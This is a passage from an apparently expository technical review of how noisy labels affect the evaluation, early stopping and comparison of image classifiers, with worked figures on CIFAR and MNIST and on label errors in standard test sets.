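Even with the correct η, the conversion cannot restore the lost precision. Suppose a researcher tests two models on separate sets of n images each, and their expected scores are p₁ and p₂. The variance of a score is p(1 − p)/n, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two. For the gap to be z standard errors wide, the researcher needs

n = z² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

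For the models with 95% and 90% clean accuracy, the calculation is:

| | Clean test labels | 40% symmetric noise, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scores | 0.950 and 0.900 | 0.572 and 0.544 |
| Sum of the two p(1 − p) terms | 0.1375 | 0.4928 |
| Squared gap | 0.00250 | 0.00077 |
| Images per model for a gap of two standard errors | 220 | 2,555 |

The noisy comparison takes about 12 times as many images because the sum of the variances is 3.6 times as large and the squared gap is 3.2 times smaller.

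CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, enough to detect a 5-point accuracy gap with either clean or noisy labels. But many noise-robust methods differ by much less. A researcher would need about 15,900 test images per model with clean labels, or 254,000 with noisy labels, to separate accuracies of 95.0% and 94.5% by two standard errors.

The factor of 12 applies when each model is tested on different images. If both models classify the same images, the researcher can compare them image by image. When their predictions agree, a wrong label changes both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. Suppose the better model is right on every image that the other gets right, and the two make identical predictions on the images that both get wrong. Then the comparison needs 76 clean images or 163 noisy ones, only about twice as many. *Binary Classifier Evaluation Without Ground Truth* uses a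 generalised form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired comparisons, to rank two classifiers with imperfect reference labels. But published tables usually give only overall accuracies, which do not allow a paired comparison.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, asked how many noisy test examples are worth one correctly labelled example when evaluating a single classifier. They assumed a known rate of mislabelling and a labeller whose mistakes are independent of the classifier's. They found that the number "can be surprisingly low" for realistic error rates.

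In general, the number of noisy labels that one clean label is worth equals the variance of the accuracy estimate from noisy labels, after the conversion above, divided by the variance with clean labels. If a two-class classifier is wrong on 10% of examples and 5% of the labels are wrong, one clean label is worth only 1.65 noisy ones. Injected noise is usually much heavier. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, one clean label is worth about 17 noisy ones for the 95% accurate model and 9 for the 90% accurate model. The factor of 12 for comparing the two models lies between these figures.

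Noisy test labels are a sensible choice when they are cheap to collect, plentiful and mostly right. These advantages don't apply to a CIFAR-10 experiment, because clean labels are already available and the number of test images is fixed.

### When the worse model comes first

Under symmetric noise, a large enough test set will put the models in the right order. Under asymmetric noise it may not. Suppose each class has one partner class, and the program changes each test label to the partner with probability r. Let B be the share of images for which the model predicts the partner of the true class. Then

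noisy accuracy = (1 − r)A + rB.

This again assumes that, within a true class, the flips are independent of the model's predictions. But the score now depends on which mistakes the model makes, because predictions of the partner class often match a flipped label and other wrong predictions never do. At r = 0.4:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Share predicted as the partner class | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
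| No errors in the partner class | 90% | 0% | 54.0% |
| All errors in the partner class | 80% | 20% | 56.0% |
| Errors spread evenly over nine classes | 85% | 1.7% | 51.7% |
| Predictions that reproduce T | 60% | 40% | 52.0% |

The model with 80% clean accuracy scores higher than the 90% model in the first row. So does any model whose clean accuracy is above 70% and whose errors all fall in the partner class.

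A network that memorises asymmetric training noise tends to make the same errors on new images. If the test labels in a noise-injection experiment contain the same noise, those errors count as correct. In the last two rows, this lets the network slightly outscore a model whose true accuracy is 25 percentage points higher.

A perfect model still has the highest possible noisy accuracy when r is below 50%, because B can't be larger than 1 − A. Cannings and colleagues prove a more general result for two classes, about the gap between a classifier's error rate and the best possible error rate. Under conditions that limit the total noise and the difference between the two classes' flip rates, the gap on true labels is at most a fixed multiple of the gap on noisy labels. If both classes have the same flip rate ρ, the multiple is 1/(1 − 2ρ), which is 5 at a rate of 40%.

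The same multiple of 5 holds for the partner flips in the table, where the best possible noisy score is 60%. The model that scores 56% is 4 points below that, so its clean error can be at most 20%, and it is exactly 20%. The model that scores 54% is 6 points below, so its clean error could be as high as 30%, but it is only 10%. A noisy score very close to the best possible one therefore guarantees good clean accuracy, but at lower noisy scores two models may be ranked in the wrong order.

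If r is known and the partners swap labels in both directions, a researcher can estimate the clean accuracy by also counting how often the test label is the partner of the predicted class. At r = 0.4, the estimate is 3 times the share of matches minus 2 times the share of partner labels. This gives 3 × 0.54 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.90 for the first model in the table and 3 × 0.56 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.80 for the second. Backward correction has the same coefficients, and they make this estimate unstable for the same reason.

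Asymmetric noise can change which prediction is best for an image, as with the ambiguous picture whose most likely class was "truck" but whose most likely label after corruption was "automobile". Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, give a three-class example in which symmetric noise leaves the boundaries between the most probable classes in place, but other transition matrices can move them.

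### If the label errors and the model's errors are related

It is safe to assume that label errors are independent of the model's errors when a program flips labels at random. The assumption is less safe when people or other programs make the labeling mistakes, because a blurred photograph can mislead both the annotator and the model. When both make the same mistake, the model's wrong answer is counted as correct.

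*Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* gives an example from satellite mapping, where researchers check a map against observations that may themselves be wrong. The measure was "producer's accuracy", the share of places of a given type that the map classifies correctly. In the scenarios studied, errors in 10% of the reference data caused this accuracy to be underestimated by 18.5% if those errors were independent of the map's errors, and overestimated by 12.3% if the two were correlated.

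Lam and Stork derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for cases where independence fails. Simple counting gives a basic version of these bounds. If a classifier disagrees with 14% of the test labels and 5% of those labels are wrong, its true error rate is between 9% and 19%. If the classifier's errors were independent of the label errors, the estimate in the two-class case would be 10%. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) describes a study by Holodnak and colleagues of ways to estimate accuracy from several noisy labellers. Methods that assumed independent labellers became less reliable as the labellers' errors became more correlated.

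### What a memorising network scores on noisy test labels

The formulas so far start from a model's clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues claimed that a memorising network reproduces T, and used this to calculate the accuracy it would have on test labels with the same noise.

For an image of true class i, the network's prediction and the test label are both j with probability T_ij², if the two are independent. Adding this up over all classes gives the probability that they match:

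Σ_j T_ij².

With symmetric noise, one term is (1 − η)² and the other K − 1 terms are (η/(K − 1))² each, so the noisy accuracy is

(1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1).

When every class sends all its errors to one other class, there are only two terms:

(1 − η)² + η².

The calculation therefore needs two assumptions. The network must reproduce T, and the program must draw the errors in the test labels separately from those in the training labels. For ten classes, the formulas give:

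| Noise in training and test labels | Clean test accuracy | Noisy test accuracy, symmetric | Noisy test accuracy, one wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 64.4% | 68% |
| 40% | 60% | 37.8% | 52% |
| 60% | 40% | 20.0% | 52% |
| 80% | 20% | 11.1% | 68% |

At 40% symmetric noise, the network's accuracy is 60% on clean test labels but 37.8% on noisy ones, because the noise affects both the predictions and the labels. Under asymmetric noise, accuracy on noisy labels (the last column) falls and then rises again. Above 50% noise, most images in a class have the same wrong label, so the network's predictions match the test labels more often as the noise increases. An accuracy of 52% on noisy labels could therefore mean either 60% or 40% on clean ones.

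The second formula does not fit the standard CIFAR-10 map, which changes labels in only half of the classes. At r = 40%, a memorising network would match all the test labels in the five unaffected classes and 52% in the others, for an average of 76%. Entering the overall noise rate of 20% into the formula would give 68%. *TrustNet* (Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues, 2020) derives a version for noise in only some classes and tests it on CIFAR-10 by swapping labels in the same five classes. The measured accuracy was within 3 points of the prediction at every noise rate except zero. When the wrong labels clustered around one target class, the largest difference was 8.7 points.

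In Chen and colleagues' split-half experiment on CIFAR-10, the measured accuracy followed both formulas. Some results were slightly lower, which they attribute partly to errors that a network makes even without noise.

They also used the symmetric formula in reverse, to estimate an unknown noise rate from held-out accuracy. If the noise is symmetric and the network has memorised it, a score of 37.8% implies a noise rate of 40%. But the estimate depends on the type of noise. If the noise rate were 40% and each class's corrupted labels all went to a single wrong class, a memorising network would score 52%, and the symmetric formula would give an estimate of only 29%.

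### Which test labels did the random-label experiments use?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random CIFAR-10 labels and plotted test error against p, the probability of redrawing a training label. They do not say whether they also corrupted the test labels. Chen and colleagues describe the test set as having "the same noise" and report that their symmetric formula fits the test-error curve perfectly.

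The two possibilities predict different curves for a network that reproduces T. Under the inclusive convention of these experiments, η = 0.9p:

| Labels redrawn, p | Wrong labels, η | Error on clean test labels | Error on noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 67.5% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

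The error rises in a straight line with clean test labels, but with noisy ones it rises quickly at first and then levels off. The measured error approached 90%, but both curves end there, so only the middle of the curve can show whether the test labels were clean.

The fit cannot be perfect, because the formula gives an error of zero at p = 0, while the small Inception network misclassified 14% of test images after training on the true labels. If those mistakes are independent of the noise, the expected error at p = 50% is about 52% for clean test labels and 71% for noisy ones, which is still a large enough difference to see on a graph.

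A good fit to the second curve would therefore be strong evidence, though not proof, that Zhang and colleagues corrupted the test labels. This inference also assumes that the networks reproduced T, since a network that did worse than that on clean labels could produce a similar curve. Example code for the paper is on GitHub, and the part that loads the test set is the place to check. Until then, it is safer not to cite the middle of this curve as a measure of clean test accuracy.

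### Two different gaps

Zhang and colleagues define generalisation error as the difference between training error and test error. This difference normally shows how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training examples. In a typical noise-injection experiment, though, training accuracy uses noisy labels and test accuracy uses clean ones, so the difference reflects a change in the type of labels as well as in the images.

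Consider two extreme networks trained with 40% symmetric noise on ten classes. One has memorised every training label and reproduces T on new images. The other always predicts the true class:

| Accuracy measured on | Memorising network | Network that always predicts the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, noisy labels | 100% | 60% |
| Training images, true labels | 60% | 100% |
| New images, noisy labels | 37.8% | 60% |
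| New images, true labels | 60% | 100% |

The memorising network's ordinary generalisation gap, measured with noisy labels on both training and test images, is 62.2 points (100% to 37.8%). Papers usually report accuracy on noisy training labels and clean test labels, which gives a gap of 40 points (100% to 60%). With true labels on both sets, the gap is zero. All three figures are correct, but generalisation theory normally deals only with the first.

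The other network has a training accuracy of 60% and a clean test accuracy of 100%, so the usual "gap" between them, training minus test, is minus 40 points. Similarly, when the MNIST network that Baygorrea and Gomes trained with 40% noise reached its best clean test accuracy of 96.5%, its accuracy on the recorded training labels can't have been above 62%. High training accuracy on noisy labels is a sign of memorisation, and a training accuracy near 1 − η may be a sign that the network has learned the true classes.

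### Shouldn't test data match training data?

One objection to clean test labels is that using them seems to break a basic rule of machine learning on purpose, namely that test examples should come from the same source as the training examples. If they do not, a low score may only show that the two sets differ.

A test set should represent the cases in which people will use the model. In these experiments, the test images come from the same source as the training images, and only the labels differ. It makes sense to corrupt the training labels because the labels a model learns from in real use may be unreliable, but the test labels are the standard by which the researcher judges the model's answers.

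Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, consider labels from users' feedback or outside reviewers appropriate for training a spam filter in an evaluation but problematic for measuring its errors. Such labels contain more errors than the best filters make, even when the filters learned from the same kind of labels. Suppose a filter misclassifies 0.5% of messages and the labels are wrong for 2%. If the errors are independent, the filter will disagree with about 2.5% of the labels. Most of its apparent errors are then the labellers' mistakes, and even a perfect filter would have a measured error rate of 2%.

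Su compares the problem to marking a quiz with an unreliable answer key. He notes that the work he reviewed on training with noisy labels, including papers by Natarajan and colleagues and by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, used correct labels for testing.

Another version of the objection is that clean test labels are unrealistic, since someone with a naturally mislabelled dataset would not have them. This is a fair complaint if researchers use the clean labels to choose a model's settings or decide when to stop training, because the method then benefits from information unavailable in real use. It does not apply to the final measurement, because someone sorting photographs of cats and dogs needs a model that identifies the animals correctly, whether or not anyone has recorded their true classes.

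In these experiments, "clean" test labels are labels to which the researchers have added no noise. They can still be wrong, because the standard test sets contain some natural errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) calls it a "fallacy" to assume that test labels are correct because they come from the same source as the training labels.

### When noisy test labels are the right choice

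Sometimes the model is supposed to predict the recorded label. A company might want to forecast which label its annotators will give an image, to plan how many second opinions to buy. If annotators call 40% of the wolves in a collection "dog", a good forecast for a wolf is a 60% chance of "wolf" and a 40% chance of "dog". This forecast would score worse on clean test labels than one that was certain of "wolf", although it describes the annotators correctly. The test set for this task should instead use new annotations made in the same way as the training labels.

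The choice matters less if the company only wants the most likely label and the noise is symmetric and below the threshold, because the same model is best for both tasks. With asymmetric noise, the best model can differ between the two tasks.

Noisy test labels are also the right choice for some scientific questions. Measuring the ordinary generalisation gap of a network trained on noisy labels requires test labels with the same noise. So does checking the formulas for a memorising network, since they predict agreement with noisy labels. A program that looks for mislabelled images by comparing predictions with the recorded labels must use those labels uncorrected.

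Researchers who want clean labels but have none can use noisy ones and allow for the errors. Su proposes a way to estimate accuracy and similar measures when the labellers' error rates are known. The method uses the classifier's predictions and the noisy labels together to estimate a range of plausible values for the accuracy. It doesn't decide beforehand which labels are correct, because any wrong decisions would affect the score.

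Another option is to pay people to check some of the test labels. *Active Testing* (Nguyen, Ramanan and Fowlkes, 2018) describes two common ways to do this. People can re-label a small part of the test set and ignore the rest, or correct mistakes as they notice them while looking through the results. The paper instead studies how to choose which items a person should check, so that a limited amount of checking gives a more accurate estimate for the whole test set.

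## Which labels may be used to tune a model and decide when to stop training?

Methods for noisy labels are meant for people who have no clean ones, but those people must still choose settings such as the learning rate, the threshold for discarding a label and the number of epochs. These choices can matter more than the method. When Baygorrea and Gomes trained an MNIST network with 40% symmetric noise and no special method for handling it, accuracy was 30 points higher at the best epoch than at the last.

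Researchers make these choices in four ways:

| Basis for the choice | Extra labels needed | What the researcher can see |
|---|---|---|
| Clean validation set | Correct labels for some held-out images | Clean accuracy, on images outside the test set |
| Noisy validation set | None | Agreement with noisy labels on held-out images |
| No validation set | None | The network's behaviour on its own training images |
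| Test accuracy | The clean test labels | Clean accuracy, on the same images that give the final score |

### Clean validation sets

A clean validation set is the most reliable basis for tuning and deciding when to stop training, because it measures what the researcher wants to know. *crowd-hpo* (2025) found that, on datasets labelled by crowds of annotators, tuning on a clean validation set brought large gains over default settings and changed the ranking of the methods. If researchers tune their own method on clean labels but run its rivals with default settings, the comparison partly measures the effect of tuning.

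Some methods also use the clean images during training. Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019), in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, describe one that weights the noisy examples to resemble a small clean set, and another that uses trusted labels to estimate the transition matrix. They object that trusted labels are rarely available in practice. These methods also assume that the clean and noisy images come from the same source, which may not hold if, for example, some classes are rarer in one set than in the other.

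Information about the correct labels can also enter tuning in less obvious ways. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) proposes using a small subset, in which the researcher already knows which labels are wrong, to tune programs that detect wrong labels. Co-teaching needs the noise rate as an input. *CA2C*, by Sheng, Sun and colleagues, counts noise rates, preset thresholds and clean subsets as "prior knowledge" that a user is unlikely to have.

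Using a clean validation set can be fair, since someone with a million web images may well be able to pay for a thousand careful labels. But every method in the comparison should then have the same thousand labels, and the comparison should include an ordinary network that simply adds them to its training set.

### What a noisy validation set guarantees

The alternative is to hold out some of the noisy training images and choose the model that agrees with most of their labels. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) justify this theoretically in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assume class-conditional noise in which images of each class keep their correct label more often than they receive any particular wrong one (T_ii > T_ij for every j ≠ i). They also assume a perfect classifier exists, which rules out ambiguous images. Under these assumptions,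 no classifier can match more than a fraction 1 − η of new noisy labels, and only a perfect classifier reaches that limit.

The reason is that every mistake has a price. If a classifier correctly predicts class i, it matches the noisy label with probability T_ii. If it predicts j instead, it matches with probability T_ij. The mistake therefore lowers noisy accuracy by T_ii − T_ij on average, which is always positive under the first assumption. Let m be the lowest such price in the matrix. Each point of clean error then costs at least m points of noisy accuracy, so

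clean error ≤ (1 − η − noisy accuracy) / m.

With 40% symmetric noise on ten classes, m is 0.6 − 0.044 = 0.556. A classifier that scores 55% on the noisy labels is five points below the ceiling of 60%, so its clean error is at most 0.05 / 0.556, or 9%. With 40% pair flipping, m is only 0.2, so the five-point gap is multiplied by 5, as with noisy test labels, and the limit is 25%.

This result applies to new images, not the training set, where a high score may only reflect memorisation. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem that has eight possible inputs, two classes and 25% noise. With eight training examples, the classifier that best fitted the labels matched all of them and had a clean accuracy of 75%. With 32 examples, many inputs had conflicting labels, so the best-fitting classifier matched only 75% of the labels, but its clean accuracy was 100%.

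A validation set is also finite, so its noisy accuracy is an estimate. With n images, the estimate exceeds the classifier's true noisy accuracy by no more than

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 images and 99% confidence, the limit is 0.048. Chen and colleagues conclude that even a small noisy validation set is reliable.

Dividing that 4.8-point bound on the error in noisy accuracy by m gives a bound on the error in clean accuracy of 8.6 points under 40% symmetric noise and 24 points under 40% pair flipping. The 4.8-point bound also applies only to a single classifier fixed in advance, whereas early stopping picks the best of many. Covering 200 epochs at once raises it to 7.0 points. These are worst cases, however. Successive epochs are scored on the same validation images with the same wrong labels, so much of the error cancels when a researcher compares them.

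### The teacher and the student

To test noisy validation, Chen and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR training labels, set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 noisy examples and trained a large network on the rest. They kept the network from the epoch with the highest noisy validation accuracy as the teacher. They then trained a second network, the student, on the teacher's predicted labels and chose its epoch in the same way. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Generalised cross-entropy is Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error.

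| Data, noise and loss | Last epoch | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40%, cross-entropy | 74.18 | 90.09 | 93.76 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40%, generalised cross-entropy | 92.72 | 92.53 | 94.50 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40%, cross-entropy | 79.47 | 89.07 | 91.49 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40%, generalised cross-entropy | 82.41 | 87.60 | 90.43 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40%, cross-entropy | 55.96 | 66.46 | 71.71 |
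| CIFAR-100, pair flipping 40%, cross-entropy | 51.11 | 54.46 | 55.61 |

Under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, using noisy labels to choose the epoch gained 16 points for cross-entropy and nothing for generalised cross-entropy, which had memorised little. The gap between the two losses was 18.5 points at the last epoch but only 2.4 points at the chosen epochs, so most of generalised cross-entropy's advantage was that it did not need early stopping. Under asymmetric noise, cross-entropy was slightly ahead at the chosen epochs, though by no more than the variation between runs.

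On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, only 60% of the original labels are correct, while the teacher classifies about 90% of new images correctly. The student therefore probably learned from much more accurate labels, and its further gain is not an effect of validation.

Chen and colleagues also tested Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with natural labelling errors. A network chosen with 14,000 noisy labels scored 69.12%, compared with 68.99% for one chosen with 14,000 clean labels.

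### When noisy early stopping works

The theorem singles out a perfect classifier, but the candidates in an experiment all make mistakes, and some mistakes lower accuracy on noisy labels more than others. With 40% of cats labelled "dog" and the rest labelled correctly, calling a cat a dog lowers the expected accuracy on that image by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while calling it a truck lowers it by 0.6. A model that often confuses cats with dogs can therefore outscore one that less often calls cats trucks, as when the model with 80% clean accuracy scored higher on noisy test labels than the model with 90% clean accuracy.

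Under symmetric noise, every mistake lowers a model's expected accuracy on the noisy labels by the same amount, so a large enough noisy validation set ranks the models correctly. Toner and Storkey prove that no other type of noise has this property for every possible set of candidates. With class-conditional noise, if every mistake in every class lowers expected accuracy equally, the noise matrix must be the matrix for symmetric noise, because each row sums to 1.

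They show that choosing a model by noisy accuracy can fail, using decision trees trained under 42% pairwise noise, in which each affected class loses labels to one partner class. The tree depth with the best noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18 points below the highest at any depth. To see how this can happen, suppose a shallow tree is right on 76% of examples and never confuses a class with its partner. It matches 0.76 × 0.58 = 44% of the noisy labels. A deep tree that reproduces the noise is right on only 58% of examples and predicts the partner class on the other 42%, but it matches 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the noisy labels.

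When Toner and Storkey trained a neural network on the same data, its accuracy on noisy labels and its accuracy on clean labels peaked at almost the same epoch. By the same arithmetic, a network that is right on more than 88% of new examples before it starts to memorise will match more noisy labels at that point than after it has memorised everything. Using noisy labels to decide when to stop may therefore work under asymmetric noise because networks tend to learn the general pattern well first. This explanation is only partial, and Toner and Storkey describe their own theory as incomplete.

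The main experiment used ten corrupted datasets and six loss functions, and training stopped after ten epochs without improvement. In 93% of the settings, stopping with noisy labels did at least as well as stopping with clean ones, allowing for the variation over three runs. On MNIST with symmetric noise and cross-entropy, clean test accuracy was 88.4% with noisy stopping, 88.3% with clean stopping and 34.2% with no early stopping. The results of noisy and clean stopping diverged once the noise was so heavy that the true class was no longer the most common label, which happened at a noise rate of 33% for the asymmetric noise used on MNIST and 90% for symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST.

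Early stopping can be the wrong choice even with clean labels. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end beat early stopping on either clean or noisy labels under all six loss functions. With forward correction, for example, accuracy was 89.6% at the end of training, 85.4% with clean stopping and 84.6% with noisy stopping. Since stopping early lowered accuracy even with clean labels, the likely cause is the ten-epoch limit, which ended training before a later improvement. Toner and Storkey warn of a similar problem at noise rates around 5%, where accuracy can fall and then rise to a second, higher peak.

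### Stopping without validation data

A validation set takes images away from training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this cost with a method called Label Wave:

1. After each epoch, count the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth it.
3. Stop when the average reaches its first low point and then stays above it for a set number of checks, and keep the network from the low point.

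The count of changed predictions falls while the network learns general patterns, because its predictions settle. When the network starts to fit wrong labels, its predictions for correctly labelled images also start to change, and the count rises again. The method can be used without knowing which labels are wrong.

Yuan and colleagues compared Label Wave with validation sets of different sizes, split off from the noisy training data. All results are for 40% symmetric noise. ELR, a method by Liu and colleagues, keeps a network's predictions close to its earlier ones.

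| Clean test accuracy (%) | 5% held out | 10% | 20% | 30% | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 80.29 | 79.93 | 78.94 | 77.38 | 81.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ELR | 90.23 | 88.99 | 88.43 | 87.24 | 90.45 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 49.69 | 48.42 | 45.96 | 43.65 | 50.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ELR | 64.53 | 62.05 | 60.09 | 57.49 | 65.36 |

A larger validation set makes the choice of epoch more precise, but the loss of training images hurts the model more than the better choice helps it. Part of Label Wave's lead over the 5% validation set must come from training on 2,500 more images. A researcher with a validation set could recover those images by using the set to choose the number of epochs and then training again on all the data, though this requires a second run.

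Label Wave also has a narrower use than a validation set. It can pick an epoch within one run, but it is a poor guide for choosing the learning rate, because a lower learning rate makes predictions change less often whether or not they are more accurate.

Baygorrea and Gomes tested another rule that needs no validation data. It uses a measure that is zero when the network gives every class the same probability or is certain of one class, and higher in between. Training stops when this measure's average over the training images peaks. On MNIST, the rule did about as well as established ones at symmetric noise rates up to 40%, but lost much more accuracy at 60% and above, where the peak came after memorisation had begun. It also did worse under pair flipping, where the peak came within the first two epochs.

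Researchers can discover such failures only by measuring clean test accuracy. Someone with a naturally mislabelled dataset cannot repeat that check and has to assume that a rule that worked on a benchmark will work on their data.

### Best epoch and last epoch

Papers on noisy labels report two scores. The best-epoch score is the highest test accuracy at any point in training. The last-epoch score is the test accuracy at the end, often averaged over the final ten epochs to smooth out fluctuations. The better a method resists memorisation, the smaller the gap between the two scores.

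Chen and colleagues' results include an extreme case, a robust loss based on mutual information. Under 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 10.4% at the last epoch, no better than guessing, but averaged 89.0% at the epochs chosen with noisy validation labels. The best-epoch score must be at least that high. The method could therefore look useless or competitive depending on which epoch is reported.

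The best-epoch score is too favourable, partly because using clean labels to decide when to stop training hides memorisation, the problem that many of these methods are said to solve.

The highest of many measurements also tends to be partly luck. At 90% accuracy, a score on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If 200 epochs all had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 90.8%. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring epochs make many of the same mistakes, but the margins between methods are often small too.

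Yuan and colleagues compared the test score at the epoch Label Wave chose with the best test score at any epoch, which gives an idea of how much test-set selection adds over a realistic stopping rule. The two scores differed by less than one point in all 42 settings, which varied the noise, dataset, network and training procedure. In two settings, the table gives the chosen epoch a higher score than the best epoch, which is impossible, so those scores were probably swapped.

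Using test accuracy to choose other settings makes the problem worse. Training with ten learning rates for 200 epochs each, for example, gives 2,000 chances to get a high score by luck. Chen and colleagues note that many earlier CIFAR-10 experiments tuned their settings on "the 10k clean samples", a description that fits the test set.

Reporting the last-epoch score avoids choosing the best epoch, but researchers still have to choose how long to train. If they settled on 120 epochs because test accuracy fell after that, they used the test labels to decide when to stop, just as they would with a best-epoch score. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) define both scores in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, along with a third, the test accuracy at the epoch chosen using a noisy validation set. They regard only the third as realistic model selection.

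### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods give an idea of current results. Sheng and colleagues train two networks together. One learns from a short list of classes that an image may belong to, and the other from the classes that it probably does not belong to. Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025), in *Drainage*, add an extra output to the network, which can absorb probability when an image does not clearly fit any class. The table sets their scores beside those of three papers from 2026 discussed earlier:

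| Clean test accuracy (%) | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Lemire Paquin and colleagues, α-MAE | 88.2 | 62.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Taha and colleagues | – | – | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang, Li and colleagues, forward correction with a margin | – | – | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues, forward correction with pretraining and Mixup | – | – | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Lemire Paquin and colleagues, α-MAE | 65.9 | 29.9 | – |
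| CIFAR-100, Sheng and colleagues | – | 41.0 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Taha and colleagues | – | – | 61.6 |

Accuracy still drops sharply in the hardest settings. On CIFAR-100, Sheng and colleagues' method scored 68.6% with 20% symmetric noise and nearly 28 points less with 80%. Taha and colleagues' method fell from 61.6% to 52.7% on the same dataset when asymmetric noise rose from 40% to 45%, close to the 50% limit for this type of noise.

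The results in the table do not improve steadily over time. The student network that Chen and colleagues trained in 2020 scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, more than five points above the 2026 result for α-MAE. The student was a large network trained with a teacher and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Published scores for Co-teaching differ even more on CIFAR-100 than in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. With 20% symmetric noise, Sheng and colleagues list a score of 43.7% at the end of training, while Chen and colleagues measured 78.2% at the same point. The lower score comes from a seven-layer network and the higher one from a 28-layer network with strong augmentation. The higher score for this 2018 method is also almost ten points above the 68.6% that Sheng and colleagues report for their own method.

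Augmentation alone can account for differences of this size. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Chen and colleagues' teacher reached 72.2% accuracy without augmentation, 86.1% with standard augmentation and 90.1% with strong augmentation. Pretraining, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment, also helps. For real-world datasets such as Clothing1M, researchers often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

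Papers may use the same name for different noise. Of two papers with "40% symmetric noise", one may use the exclusive convention and the other the inclusive one. For asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Taha and colleagues describe changing cats to dogs but not dogs to cats. This affects four classes instead of five, so a nominal 40% makes 16% of the labels wrong instead of 20%. On CIFAR-100, they change labels within each superclass, while Chen and colleagues use pair flipping. Sheng and colleagues call their synthetic dataset "CIFAR100N", which is nearly the same name that Taha and colleagues use for a set of labels from human annotators, CIFAR-100N.

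Tuning also differs between methods. Taha and colleagues chose the settings for their own method on a random 20% validation split with 40% asymmetric noise, then reused them at other noise rates. They mostly kept the original implementations' settings for rival methods. Sheng and colleagues took most of their rivals' scores from earlier papers. They describe their own method as needing no prior knowledge, but they examine its two main settings by comparing test accuracy. If they also used that comparison to choose the values, clean test labels helped tune the method.

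Such choices affect even the weakest method in a table. Taha and colleagues trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, it scored 82.5%, behind their method at 84.7% but ahead of all five other robust losses. A reader can tell how much of a new method's score comes from how it handles noise only if the comparison includes a well-tuned ordinary network, stopped by the same rule as the other methods.

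## How accurate are the labels of the "clean" test sets?

The "clean" test sets still contain the original annotators' mistakes, although nobody has deliberately corrupted their labels. The known error rate ranges from about one label in 700 on MNIST to one in 17 on CIFAR-100.

### How researchers found the errors

Checking every label by hand is expensive. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), therefore had a program pick out suspicious examples in ten test sets and asked people to look at those. The program used confident learning, the method behind the CleanLab tool, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. It assumes class-conditional noise and works as follows:

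1. Get class probabilities for each image from a network that did not train on that image, so that it cannot have memorised the label.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all images with its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an image labelled "cat" has a probability of "frog" above the frog threshold, count it as a frog labelled "cat". If several classes pass their thresholds, take the most probable one.
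4. Rescale the counts to match the number of images with each label, and read off the estimated number of errors.
5. Flag that many images, starting with those whose recorded label is furthest behind the most probable alternative.

The thresholds allow for a network that is more confident about some classes than others. If images labelled "frog" have an average frog probability of 0.9, an image labelled "cat" with a frog probability of 0.85 does not count as a frog, even though the network gives "frog" the highest probability.

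Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image and chose between the recorded label, the network's alternative, both and neither. Northcutt and colleagues kept the recorded label if at least three workers backed it, and otherwise counted it as an error:

| Test set | Flagged | Errors confirmed | Share of test set | Workers agreed on the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
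| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

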